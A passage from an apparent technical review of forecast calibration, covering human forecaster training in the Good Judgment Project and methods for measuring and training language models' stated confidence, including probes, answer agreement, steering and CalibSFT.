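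In the model, however, recalibration could have supplied most of training's benefit. The model's formula for the expected Brier score gives 0.242 without training and 0.226 with it. Ideal recalibration of both groups would lower these to about 0.145 and 0.143, leaving roughly a tenth of the difference. The same calculation for superforecasters and untrained individuals leaves about a quarter of the difference, so the people selected as superforecasters discriminated better as well as being better calibrated.

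These figures are rough because the model fits the scores imperfectly. Untrained individuals scored 0.21 and superforecasters 0.08, where the model gives 0.24 and 0.13. The estimates also imply that untrained individuals were overconfident by far more than the 4 points that Moore and colleagues measured over a wider range of questions and dates. The model's estimate of noise may therefore be too high. It could also include a consistent habit of giving extreme probabilities, which is not random error. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that the noise term might capture systematic effects, but think this is unlikely because the model recovered the right values in simulations.

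Averaging people's forecasts can also reduce noise without training the forecasters. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise.

### Motivation, updating and selection

The control group did no alternative exercise, so it is difficult to rule out that trained forecasters did better because the training made them try harder. But in the fourth year, trained forecasters reported spending 3.7 hours a week on the tournament, compared with 4.1 for untrained forecasters. The two groups also made similar total numbers of forecasts.

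Trained forecasters revised their forecasts more often than untrained ones. Scores are averaged over time, so a person who checks the news and updates will beat an equally skilled person who does not. Trained people made 1.58 forecasts per question in the first year and 4.27 in the third, compared with 1.35 and 1.90 for untrained people. Chang and colleagues estimate that extra updating accounted for about a fifth of training's effect in those two years, and found no significant contribution in the others. Training had its smallest effect in the third year, when the difference in updating was largest, which suggests that updating was not the main reason training helped. However, forecasters chose how often to update, so people who updated often may have differed in other ways.

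Selection is a bigger problem for the superforecasters. The organisers chose them for their scores and then put them in teams with other successful forecasters, so their results cannot show the effect of feedback. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, found that the best forecasters had better reasoning skills and knew more about politics. They also spent more time on their forecasts, updated more often and regarded forecasting as a skill that needs practice. People with those traits might get more out of feedback, or might have forecast well without it.

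The tournament offers only weak evidence about which part of the training worked. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principle they had used. Those who cited comparison classes (the record of similar past events) had better scores, while those who cited post-mortems, the principle closest to learning from outcomes, had worse ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that people usually hold post-mortems after bad forecasts, so the worse scores do not show that reviewing outcomes is harmful.

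### Whether calibration training transfers

Many calibration courses use general-knowledge questions because the answers are available immediately. These courses help with forecasting only if people apply what they learn to questions about the future. The laboratory studies by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff and by Kelly and Mandel found only patchy transfer.

The Good Judgment Project provides the best evidence of useful transfer. After an hour of training, people made better forecasts for months on subjects as different as bond yields and the Syrian civil war. But the quiz with feedback was only one part of that training, and nobody has tested it alone. The improvement could have come from the advice about base rates and averaging.

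Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who sells calibration training, reports a more direct test. In 1997, he trained 16 technology analysts and then asked them how likely 20 industry events, such as the release of a new Intel chip, were to happen within about five months. Their forecasts were close to calibrated, while those of 16 untrained chief information officers were very overconfident. But he did not assign people to the groups at random, and the analysts predicted industry events for a living, so they might have done better than the officers even without training.

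The oil company Royal Dutch Shell reportedly succeeded by training its geologists on cases that closely resembled their real work, so the skill needed little transfer. The geologists had been giving a 40% chance of oil to sites that had it less than 20% of the time. Shell gave them files on old wells with the results removed, asked for probabilities and then told them what the drilling had found. Afterwards, about three in ten of the sites they rated at 30% produced oil. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the training.

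Long-range forecasts rarely allow this. The longest question in the data Moore and colleagues analysed was open for 549 days, so even the tournament cannot show whether its training would improve forecasts of events a decade away.

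## Information in a model that its stated confidence leaves out

A language model that states 85% confidence in every answer may still have information that distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers can check for this more directly in a model than in a person, by asking it the same question fifty times and comparing the answers, and by recording its internal activity while it processes the question. If these signals separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence does, the poor stated confidence is at least partly a failure to report information the model has.

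Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that models could estimate the probability that their own answers were correct. In one method, the model sees its own answer and judges whether it is true or false, and the researcher reads off the probability that the model assigns to the word "True". Users don't normally see this probability, and it can contain information that the model's stated confidence lacks.

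### Stated confidence, answer agreement and probes

The simplest way to measure a model's uncertainty is to ask for its confidence as a number, but stated confidence depends heavily on the format of the question. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats. The models gave a number from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and chose whether to answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for passing. The numbers and the labels had a rank correlation of only 0.13, and the numbers had almost no relation to the choice between answering and passing (−0.07).

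Under that scoring, answering has a higher expected score than declining whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. The models stated a confidence of 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet they declined to answer in 27% of those cases.

A second measure is answer agreement, which is how often a model's answers match when it is asked the same question several times with some randomness in its word choice. If eight answers out of ten name the same city, agreement is 80%. A related measure, semantic entropy, groups answers by meaning and computes −Σ p ln p over the groups' shares p. It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and 0.50 for a split of eight to two. Measuring agreement requires no access to the model's internals, but generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. Agreement also fails as a measure when a model repeats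 the same mistake every time.

The third measure is a probe. Each layer of a language model turns the text into a list of numbers, usually several thousand, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from one such list, h, whether the model's answer is right:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b using answers they have already marked, then test the probe on other answers. Fitting the probe uses outcome feedback but does not change the model. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the predicted probability is higher the further the activations lie along it.

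*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared probes with stated confidence in five open models on factual, logical and mathematical questions. The probes' AUROC was higher by 0.05 to 0.15, depending on the subject and on whether the model had already answered. The probes also had lower ECE, but that comparison favours them because, unlike the stated confidence, they had been fitted to outcomes from the same datasets. Some of the gain in AUROC may also come from the probes learning which questions in those datasets are hard.

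### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, examined where a model's activations carry information about its success rate and its stated confidence. They studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and recorded the share that were right. They then fitted one probe to predict this share and another to predict the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem.

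In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation in success rates on new questions, and the confidence probe explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The two probes used almost perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular). Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so the probes' directions were nearly as unrelated as random ones.

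Two signals can be related even if their directions are perpendicular, just as tall people tend to be heavier even though height and weight are plotted on perpendicular axes. Miao and Ungar therefore removed from the activations the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, and found that a probe for stated confidence kept 96–99% of its predictive power. The strongest correlation they found between the two sets of directions was 0.40. Stated confidence thus seems to use little of the accuracy information, though it may use some.

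The correction has two stages. First, a probe predicts the model's success rate from its activations at the end of the question, and isotonic regression calibrates this prediction. Second, steering changes the model's activations while it states its confidence, to move the number it writes towards the calibrated prediction.

To find the direction for steering, Miao and Ungar gave the model each question with eleven different instructions, ranging from extreme caution to none. For each question, they took the model's average activations when it stated high confidence and subtracted the average when it stated low confidence. The direction is the mean of these differences over questions. Steering adds α times this direction to the activations, so a positive α raises stated confidence and a negative α lowers it. For Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, average confidence was 45% without steering,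 29% at α = −0.5 and 71% at α = 0.5. So if the probe predicts a 29% success rate on a question, the method uses an α of about −0.5.

The table shows results on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The squared error compares stated confidence with each question's success rate instead of with a single right or wrong answer, so it is lower than an ordinary Brier score.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Squared error before | Squared error after | Squared error after a refit alone |
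|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.024 | at most 0.062 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 0.159 | 0.021 | at most 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 0.167 | 0.035 | at most 0.037 |

The last column is calculated from the paper's figures. Refitting the original stated confidence to these same questions would lower the error by the average squared gap, which is at least the square of the average gap, or ECE².

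For Qwen, this simple refit would have done almost as well as steering, and for Mistral it would have produced at least 89% of the improvement. Based on these figures, the probe's extra information could account for a large gain only in Llama. Miao and Ungar do not report AUROC, so it is unclear how much better the steered confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Their experiment does show that stated confidence can be changed without retraining the model, and that a probe can supply a separate target for each question.

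### Similar calibration error but different resolution

Ghosh and colleagues compared all three measures on factual and mathematical questions. In their pooled results, ECE was 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for the probe and 0.043 for agreement, differences too small to distinguish from chance. But agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. The researchers seem to have calculated these ECEs after recalibrating each measure for each combination of model and question set, because the models' raw confidence was mostly 90 or higher and could not have been calibrated on questions they usually got wrong.

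The pooled figures also cover different questions for each measure. In a follow-up run with nearly the same ECEs, stated confidence was available for 1,166 questions and agreement for 2,451. The fairer comparison uses the 842 questions that had all three signals. The models answered 28% of these correctly.

| Signal | ECE (10 bins) | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
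| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.068 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement had the worst ECE but the best Brier score, because its advantage in resolution outweighed its extra calibration error. The highest possible resolution equals the outcome variance, which was 0.202. Stated confidence reached about 16% of that maximum, the probe 25% and agreement 31%.

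Even the 16% may overstate how informative stated confidence is. Someone who knew only which model and question set an answer came from could state the average accuracy for that combination and achieve some resolution. Recalibrating separately for each combination gives all three signals this advantage. If it accounted for 0.02 of each signal's resolution, agreement's remaining resolution would be nearly four times that of stated confidence, rather than twice.

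The probe's result is harder to interpret, because Ghosh and colleagues trained it to predict whether a model's repeated answers would disagree, not whether they would be right. For 9 of the 11 usable combinations of model and factual question set, a classifier that used only the words in the question did as well as the probe at the shallowest layer where the probe was informative. Deeper layers gave better predictions.

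Agreement is not always the best signal of correctness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested gpt-4.1-mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a difficult science benchmark. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31 against 0.21 for stated confidence, but stated confidence kept errors lower when only the most confident answers were accepted. With so few questions, neither difference is reliable.

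### Shared difficulty and knowledge of one's own abilities

A signal that predicts a model's errors may reflect only how hard the question is for models in general, not knowledge of that particular model. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested this with 20 models on six benchmarks covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming. They asked each model to say yes or no to whether it could answer each question, and compared these judgments with the model's results.

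They first analysed how far the models' judgments had a common source. Their method assumes that each model has a hidden continuous signal for each question and answers yes when the signal exceeds the model's own threshold. Two models can share the same signal but answer yes at very different rates because their thresholds differ. Almost every disagreement then has the same form, with the less cautious model answering yes and the more cautious one no. They used this pattern to estimate the correlation between each pair of models' hidden signals, then looked for common factors behind all the correlations.

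On factual questions based on the SQuAD dataset, one factor explained about 55% of the variation in the hidden signals. The models' assessments of which questions were hard largely matched, and the models differed mainly in how readily they answered yes. The mathematics and programming results violated the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat that part of the analysis as exploratory.

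A single common factor doesn't rule out some self-knowledge, so the study also compared the models in pairs. If each model's stated confidence reflects its own abilities, the more confident model in a pair should do better on the question. The rank correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance averaged only 0.04 on the SQuAD questions and 0.03 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. Even these small correlations disappeared when the two models had similar overall accuracy.

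The MATH problems seemed to be an exception, with a correlation of 0.07 that persisted among equally accurate models. This correlation came from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason step by step. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it before answering. Moran and Whiting exclude this from self-knowledge, which they define as assessing an ability without using it. However, for a user who wants reliable confidence, having the model try the problem first is a good method.

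The study is strong evidence that a model's yes-or-no judgments contain little knowledge of its own particular abilities, but those judgments could still be informative. If every model answered the same 60 of 100 questions correctly and said yes to exactly those 60, each model's confidence would perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The pairwise comparison would show no sign of this, because the models would never differ. The models in the study judged shared difficulty much less accurately than in this example. On the SQuAD questions, the main confidence factor had a correlation of 0.59 with the main performance factor, but only 0.23 on questions that divided the models.

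In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) studied a question similar to Moran and Whiting's, but with probes. They predicted whether a model would answer correctly from its own activations or from those of other models reading the same question. A model's own activations generally gave little or no advantage. The models were right or wrong together on roughly 80% of the questions, so another model's activations were a good substitute. On factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the model's own activations raised AUROC by 0.015 to 0.034, but they gave no such advantage in mathematics. Models therefore seem to have a little private information about which facts they can recall.

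*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also found that, after accounting for difficulty, activations from early in a model's reasoning added little to predictions across different questions but still helped distinguish between two answers to the same question. The question's difficulty is the same for both answers, so the difference must lie in how the model was working on each one.

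Moran and Whiting also trained a simple classifier on the text that a model wrote while judging whether it could answer, using features such as length and words like "maybe" and "stuck". On three of the six benchmarks, this classifier predicted correctness better than the share of "yes" judgments in 20 repeated attempts. For GPT-4o on MMLU, the classifier's AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.63 for the share of "yes" judgments and 0.64 for a classifier that used only the question. The reasoning text therefore contained useful cues that neither the question's surface features nor the final judgment captured.

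### Testing for unreported information

These results suggest a test to run before training a model to state better confidence. One marks a set of the model's answers and compares the AUROC of its stated confidence with that of other signals on the same answers, using questions that were not used to fit any probe. AUROC is the right measure because a refit can lower ECE without adding information. The comparison should include a classifier given only the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved predictions of correctness by about three percentage points or less over features of the prompt. A probe with a high AUROC may therefore have learned mostly which topics are hard. Training could still teach a model to use such cues, but they would not be evidence that it had private information about its answers.

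*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports some different results from a similar test, though its models gave yes-or-no verdicts instead of probabilities. A model with 0.6 billion parameters had to judge whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time, so its verdicts were no better than chance. The gap between its internal scores for "yes" and "no" still distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.89, and a probe reached 0.96. Most of the information had survived until the last step, where the threshold for answering yes was far too low. Correcting the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect.

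The same model also said yes to every question about where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. With two or three moves, the gap between its scores had an AUROC of 0.59 and the probe had 0.70, so its activations contained information that its output scores did not reflect. With four to six moves, the AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.58, neither much better than chance, so correcting the threshold could have achieved little.

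When another signal does beat stated confidence, training has something to bring out. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a direct way to do this, which is to fine-tune a model to write down the score that a calibrated probe gives it. Rewards can also work. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, started from two models and measured stated confidence after correctness-only reinforcement learning, as well as the predictions of a separate classifier. They then trained the original models with a scoring-rule reward that also took account of the model's confidence in its reasoning. On mathematics, the AUROCs were:

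| Model | Stated confidence, correctness-only training | Separate classifier | Stated confidence, scoring-rule reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The newer model's stated confidence caught up with the classifier, while the older model's closed only a little over half the gap. Training can also fail completely. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that a probe on Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of 0.805, compared with 0.554 for the model's stated confidence. Fine-tuning the model on how often its answers agreed failed at first, because nearly all the training targets were high and the model saw almost no examples of when to state low confidence.

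If no other signal separates a model's true answers from its false ones better than its stated confidence does, the model may have reached a real limit on how well it can tell them apart. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a plausible case. When a model gives a false answer by drawing on associations it has learned about the subject, its activations largely overlap with those for true answers, and standard detection methods fail. False answers that don't draw on such associations have different activations and are easier to detect.

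A failed probe does not prove that the model lacks the information. The information may lie in another layer, take a form that a simple classifier can't detect, or require more examples to find. A probe can also fail because it was trained on questions unlike the ones it is tested on. When Lee and Lee took a classifier trained on mathematics and tested it on other subjects, its AUROC for Qwen3-8B fell to 0.57. Stated confidence did better on those subjects, with an AUROC of 0.65 for the original model and 0.69 for the model trained with the scoring-rule reward.

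The result also depends on when confidence is measured. Kale asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after they answered mathematics problems. The average AUROC rose from 0.61 before they answered to 0.77 after, so the apparent limit in the first measurement was partly due to a lack of computation.

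## Models whose stated confidence stays at a few high values

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values a model actually writes, and most models write very few different ones. This can keep a scoring-rule reward from teaching a model to make its stated confidence reflect what it can tell about its answers.

Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven small open models 524 trivia questions each and requested a confidence from 0 to 100 for each answer. On average, 91.7% of their answers came with a confidence of 95 or more, and two models never went below 50. AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, so the few lower numbers carried some information about whether an answer was correct. Averaged over the seven models, stated confidence correlated at 0.50 with question difficulty.

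Larger models also state the same few confidence values most of the time. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that each model's three most common values covered 78% to 92% of its answers. They still report AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88, which is possible in principle because even two values can separate right answers from wrong ones. But Gemini's 0.79 looks too high, because the model stated 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those, barely above its overall accuracy of 78%.

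### Reinforcement learning from a concentrated start

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Shuoyuan Wang and colleagues studied how stated confidence that stays at a few high values affects reinforcement learning. They sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems. Each model stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of its responses, and wrong answers got the same few high values as right ones.

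They then trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, a method from Damani and colleagues that rewards correctness and subtracts the squared gap between confidence and outcome. Across RLCR and two other methods with calibration rewards, ECE fell from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. The eight responses to each question contained only about five different confidence values on average.

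The trained model's confidence also varied little with difficulty. The model solved 91% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark and 52% in the harder MinervaMath benchmark, a difference of 39.1 percentage points, but its average confidence differed by only 9.7 points. It was slightly underconfident on MATH-500 and overconfident by 23 points on MinervaMath.

RLCR looks better in tests of the finished model than in its training curves. Averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks, AUROC was 0.72 for the original model and 0.82 after training. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rise, from 0.64 to 0.83, with the same model and training problems. RLCR training kept only questions with a mixture of right and wrong responses, which removed the very easy and very hard ones that are simplest to tell apart, and this may be why the training curves look worse.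 Whatever the reason, starting with confidence concentrated at a few high values did not stop reinforcement learning from improving discrimination, though it is unclear how much it limited the improvement.

### Why a model rarely learns values it rarely states

Suppose a model has written an answer with probability p of being right and now has to choose one of K confidence values. It chooses c_i with probability π_i, computed from a logit η_i. Under the Brier reward, the expected reward for c_i is

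u_i = −(c_i − p)² − p(1 − p).

Let J = Σ π_i u_i be the average reward over the model's choices. Wang and colleagues show that J changes with each logit at the rate

∂J/∂η_i = π_i (u_i − J).

Training favours confidence values with above-average rewards, but the gradient for each value is proportional to how often the model already states it. If the model states one value with probability 1 − ε, the magnitudes of these gradients sum to at most 2ε. So if the model states one value 99% of the time, the total is at most 0.02, however wrong that value is.

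Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and a model states 0.95 confidence in 99% of cases and 0.30 in the other 1%. The expected reward is −0.63 for stating 0.95 and −0.21 for stating 0.30, the honest number. But the gradient raises the logit of 0.30 at a rate of only 0.004, because the model rarely states it. The rate would be 0.106, about 25 times as high, if the model stated each number half the time. If responses are sampled in groups of eight, about 92% of the groups will contain only 0.95, with no honest number to reward.

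Stating only a few high confidence values can greatly increase a model's Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected Brier score is at least p(1 − p) plus the squared distance from p to the nearest value the model states. With p = 0.3 and no stated value below 0.8, the expected score is at least 0.21 + 0.25 = 0.46.

The gradient bound concerns the speed of learning, not its endpoint. It treats each answer separately, but a network uses the same weights for every question, so low confidence learned on one question can spread to others. The bound also allows a model to move probability between two values it already uses often, such as 0.95 and 0.85. That would lower ECE with little effect on discrimination, which fits the training curves.

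### Supervised fine-tuning on confidence targets

Supervised fine-tuning avoids this difficulty because the training data supply the target number. If the model gives that number a probability of π, the gradient that raises its logit is 1 − π, which is largest for the numbers the model almost never writes.

*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) used this approach on GPT-3 with about 10,000 arithmetic questions. The target for each question was GPT-3's success rate on that type of question. An easy product such as 10 × 10 could get a low target because GPT-3 failed at most two-digit multiplication. After training on addition and subtraction, the model had a Brier score of 0.220 on new questions that each had several right answers, compared with 0.341 for a constant confidence chosen on the training set. On multiplication and division, it scored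 0.155, no better than the 0.153 for a constant confidence.

Lin and colleagues noticed that the fine-tuned model seemed to write only the confidence values it had seen in training. They also found that showing GPT-3 fifty examples in the prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning it, and took this as tentative evidence that the model already had relevant information and only needed to learn how to express it.

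*Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used a finer target, the model's success rate over ten attempts at each question. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.81 on the kind of school mathematics used in training, and from 0.50 to 0.63 on the harder MATH-500 problems. For a smaller Qwen model, it rose from 0.50 to 0.68 on the school mathematics and hardly at all on MATH-500.

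Training on success rates can teach a model which questions are hard, but right and wrong answers to the same question get the same target. Training can also continue after fine-tuning. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 method by Xu and colleagues that fine-tuned a model on success rates and then applied a Brier-based reward.

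### How CalibSFT works

CalibSFT, the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, is also a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model first answers each of 36,915 training questions 50 times, and a program marks the answers. If q is the share of right answers to a question, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the confidence target for that answer is

target = ½q + ½z.

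If 20 of 50 answers are right, a success rate of 40%, the right answers get a target confidence of 0.7 and the wrong ones get 0.2. The average target is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4, the same as the success rate. The researchers then replace the confidence in each response with its target and leave the reasoning and answer unchanged.

The model solved many questions either every time or never, so 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1. Training on all of them would teach the model to concentrate its stated confidence at 0 and 1 instead of at a few high values. To avoid this, the researchers balanced the training set by drawing 349 examples for each of the 100 possible targets, 34,900 in total.

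During fine-tuning, the model learns to write the target confidence after every response, but it learns to imitate the reasoning and answers of correct responses only. It can therefore learn to recognise its mistakes without being trained to make them. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as usual.

Wang and colleagues prove that with these targets, if a model has to give one number for a question, the success rate still gets the best expected score under any proper scoring rule. But their fine-tuning does not use such a rule. It treats "0.70" and "0.20" as different pieces of text and ignores the numerical distance between them. Without balancing, a model that could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones would learn to write 0.70 in 40% of cases and 0.20 in 60%, instead of 0.40 every time. Those numbers would be random, like those of predictor C in the first section. The Brier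 reward in the next stage can correct this because it penalises distance.

### Results with five reinforcement learning methods

Fine-tuning alone had mixed effects. On the eight mathematics benchmarks, it raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.80 and lowered ECE from 0.34 to 0.14. On eight benchmarks of general reasoning and factual knowledge, it lowered ECE from 0.47 to 0.25 but also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. The balanced targets also made the model's stated confidence far too low on easy questions. The model solved 95% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, but its ECE on them rose from 0.03 to 0.31. ECE returned to 0.03 after RLCR.

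The table compares reinforcement learning starting from the original Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning after CalibSFT. The methods differ mainly in how they reward confidence. ReDoubt, for example, uses a logarithmic score, while DCPO uses the plain distance from a target, which is not a proper scoring rule.

| Method | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Correct, mathematics | AUROC, general | ECE, general | Correct, general |
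|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.14 → 0.09 | 65.3% → 67.2% | 0.69 → 0.71 | 0.31 → 0.18 | 44.0% → 45.7% |
| ReDoubt | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.17 → 0.14 | 65.6% → 67.6% | 0.70 → 0.74 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 43.7% → 45.6% |
| CoCA | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.20 → 0.19 | 63.6% → 65.1% | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 43.7% → 45.6% |
| DCPO | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.12 → 0.10 | 64.7% → 64.8% | 0.68 → 0.73 | 0.32 → 0.17 | 44.0% → 44.8% |
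| C3RL | 0.68 → 0.80 | 0.28 → 0.14 | 65.6% → 66.2% | 0.62 → 0.63 | 0.48 → 0.17 | 43.4% → 44.6% |

CalibSFT improved average calibration and discrimination for all five methods, and ECE fell in 61 of the 80 combinations of method and benchmark. For RLCR and DCPO, the improvement was much larger than the variation between three training runs. On MinervaMath, where RLCR had been very overconfident, its AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.73 and its ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.12. The model's stated confidence also varied more. Its three most common values covered 68% of answers on the mathematics benchmarks after RLCR alone, compared with 21% when it had gone through CalibSFT first.

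Nearly all of the gain in accuracy on general questions comes from one benchmark, LiveBenchReasoning. The original model got 53% right on it, and RLCR alone reduced that to 32%. Applying CalibSFT before RLCR gave 42%, so CalibSFT reduced the loss in accuracy on this benchmark but did not improve on the original model.

The two sides of the comparison also used different amounts of computation. Fine-tuning took only 9 GPU-hours, but generating 50 answers per question took about 147, more than the 127 needed for 200 steps of RLCR. Since the gradient argument implies slow learning, a fairer test would train plain RLCR for longer. With ten answers per question instead of 50, CalibSFT needed about 32 GPU-hours for generation and discriminated about as well before reinforcement learning.

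### Which parts of CalibSFT matter

The mixed target, a weighted average of the success rate and the answer's own correctness, is important. Wang and colleagues varied the weight on the success rate and measured AUROC after fine-tuning on a smaller dataset.

| Weight on success rate | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
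| 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

With a weight of 1 on the success rate, right and wrong answers to the same question get the same target. With a weight of 0, every target is 0 or 1, so the model learns to write one of those two numbers. Damani and colleagues avoided this problem with a classifier trained on right-or-wrong labels because they read its probability directly. A model trained to write the labels may have a 70% probability of writing "1.00", but the reader sees only the number it writes. Equal weights are a natural compromise because half is the largest weight on the success rate that still gives every right answer a higher target than every wrong one, even across questions of different difficulty.

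Imitating only correct reasoning also helped. AUROC on the mathematics benchmarks fell from 0.80 to 0.77 when the model imitated wrong solutions as well, and was 0.78 when it learned confidence from correct responses alone. Training the confidence but not the reasoning reduced accuracy from 59% to 44%.

The evidence for balancing is weaker. Before reinforcement learning, a model fine-tuned on unbalanced targets had a slightly better AUROC than one fine-tuned on balanced targets (0.82 against 0.80), although 76% of its confidences were at the extremes. Balancing is supposed to help during reinforcement learning, when the model would try more confidence values, but Wang and colleagues do not report reinforcement learning from the unbalanced model.

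Their test of different confidence formats also suggests that a model doesn't need many confidence values. When the model could report its confidence only as "low", "medium" or "high", CalibSFT raised RLCR's AUROC on mathematics by 6.0 points, compared with 4.5 points on a scale with steps of 0.01. The benefit may therefore come less from the number of values than from starting with a model that gives low confidence to the answers that are likely to be wrong.

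### Whether a flat AUROC shows a discriminative limit

In the CalibSFT results, the same model trained with the same scoring-rule rewards discriminated better after different preparation, so at least part of its earlier shortfall came from the training procedure. Flat AUROC during this kind of training is therefore not enough to conclude that a model has reached its discriminative limit.

This does not settle whether CalibSFT brought out information the model already had or taught it something new. The training data came from more than 1.8 million marked answers, from which a model could learn which kinds of solution tend to fail. Experiments by Fan and colleagues suggest that much of the information was already there. They averaged over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the number it did write. This alone raised the original model's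 AUROC on mathematics from 0.64 to 0.77. For a model trained only on correctness, it raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.86, about the same as for RLCR measured in the same way (0.85).

Fan and colleagues also propose CREDO, a method that replaces the written number with two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. The model's confidence is the relative probability of the two tokens. Because this is continuous, training can adjust it directly after every answer, without waiting for the model to produce a better number. In one set of runs on mathematics, CREDO's AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.84 for RLCR. When Fan and colleagues trained the same two tokens through a reward instead, AUROC was 0.87 and ECE rose from 0.09 to 0.26. A separate classifier attached to a model trained only on correctness reached an AUROC of 0.90, so RLCR's written confidence left out information that was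 available from a similar model.

CalibSFT still helps when confidence is computed from digit probabilities. In Wang and colleagues' own experiment, this method gave an AUROC of 0.84 for RLCR alone and 0.88 with CalibSFT first, nearly the same difference as for the written numbers.

CalibSFT did not change discrimination on three sets of factual questions. RLCR's AUROC stayed at about 0.82 on TriviaQA, 0.77 on PopQA and 0.59 on HotpotQA. The model may have reached a real limit on these questions, but all its training problems were mathematical, so these results cannot show what it would have learned from outcome feedback on factual answers.

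## Learning from single chance outcomes in gene experiments and football

When a model answers the same mathematics problem fifty times, a program can mark every answer, and the share that are right is a good estimate of the model's chance of answering correctly. A forecast of an event can be marked only once. If a football team has a 70% chance of winning, the game ends in a win or a loss, and nobody observes the 70%. In one study, training on single outcomes like these produced well-calibrated models, while in another it made calibration worse.

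### One result from a 70% chance

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a model in training samples two forecasts of it, 0.7 and 0.9. Each forecast's reward is its negative Brier score.

| Forecast | Reward if the event happens | Reward if it does not | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |

The honest forecast has the better average reward, as it must under a proper scoring rule. But the event happens seven times out of ten, and each time the overconfident forecast gets the better reward. Most updates therefore push the model toward overconfidence, and it learns the honest forecast only because the updates in the other direction are four times as large.

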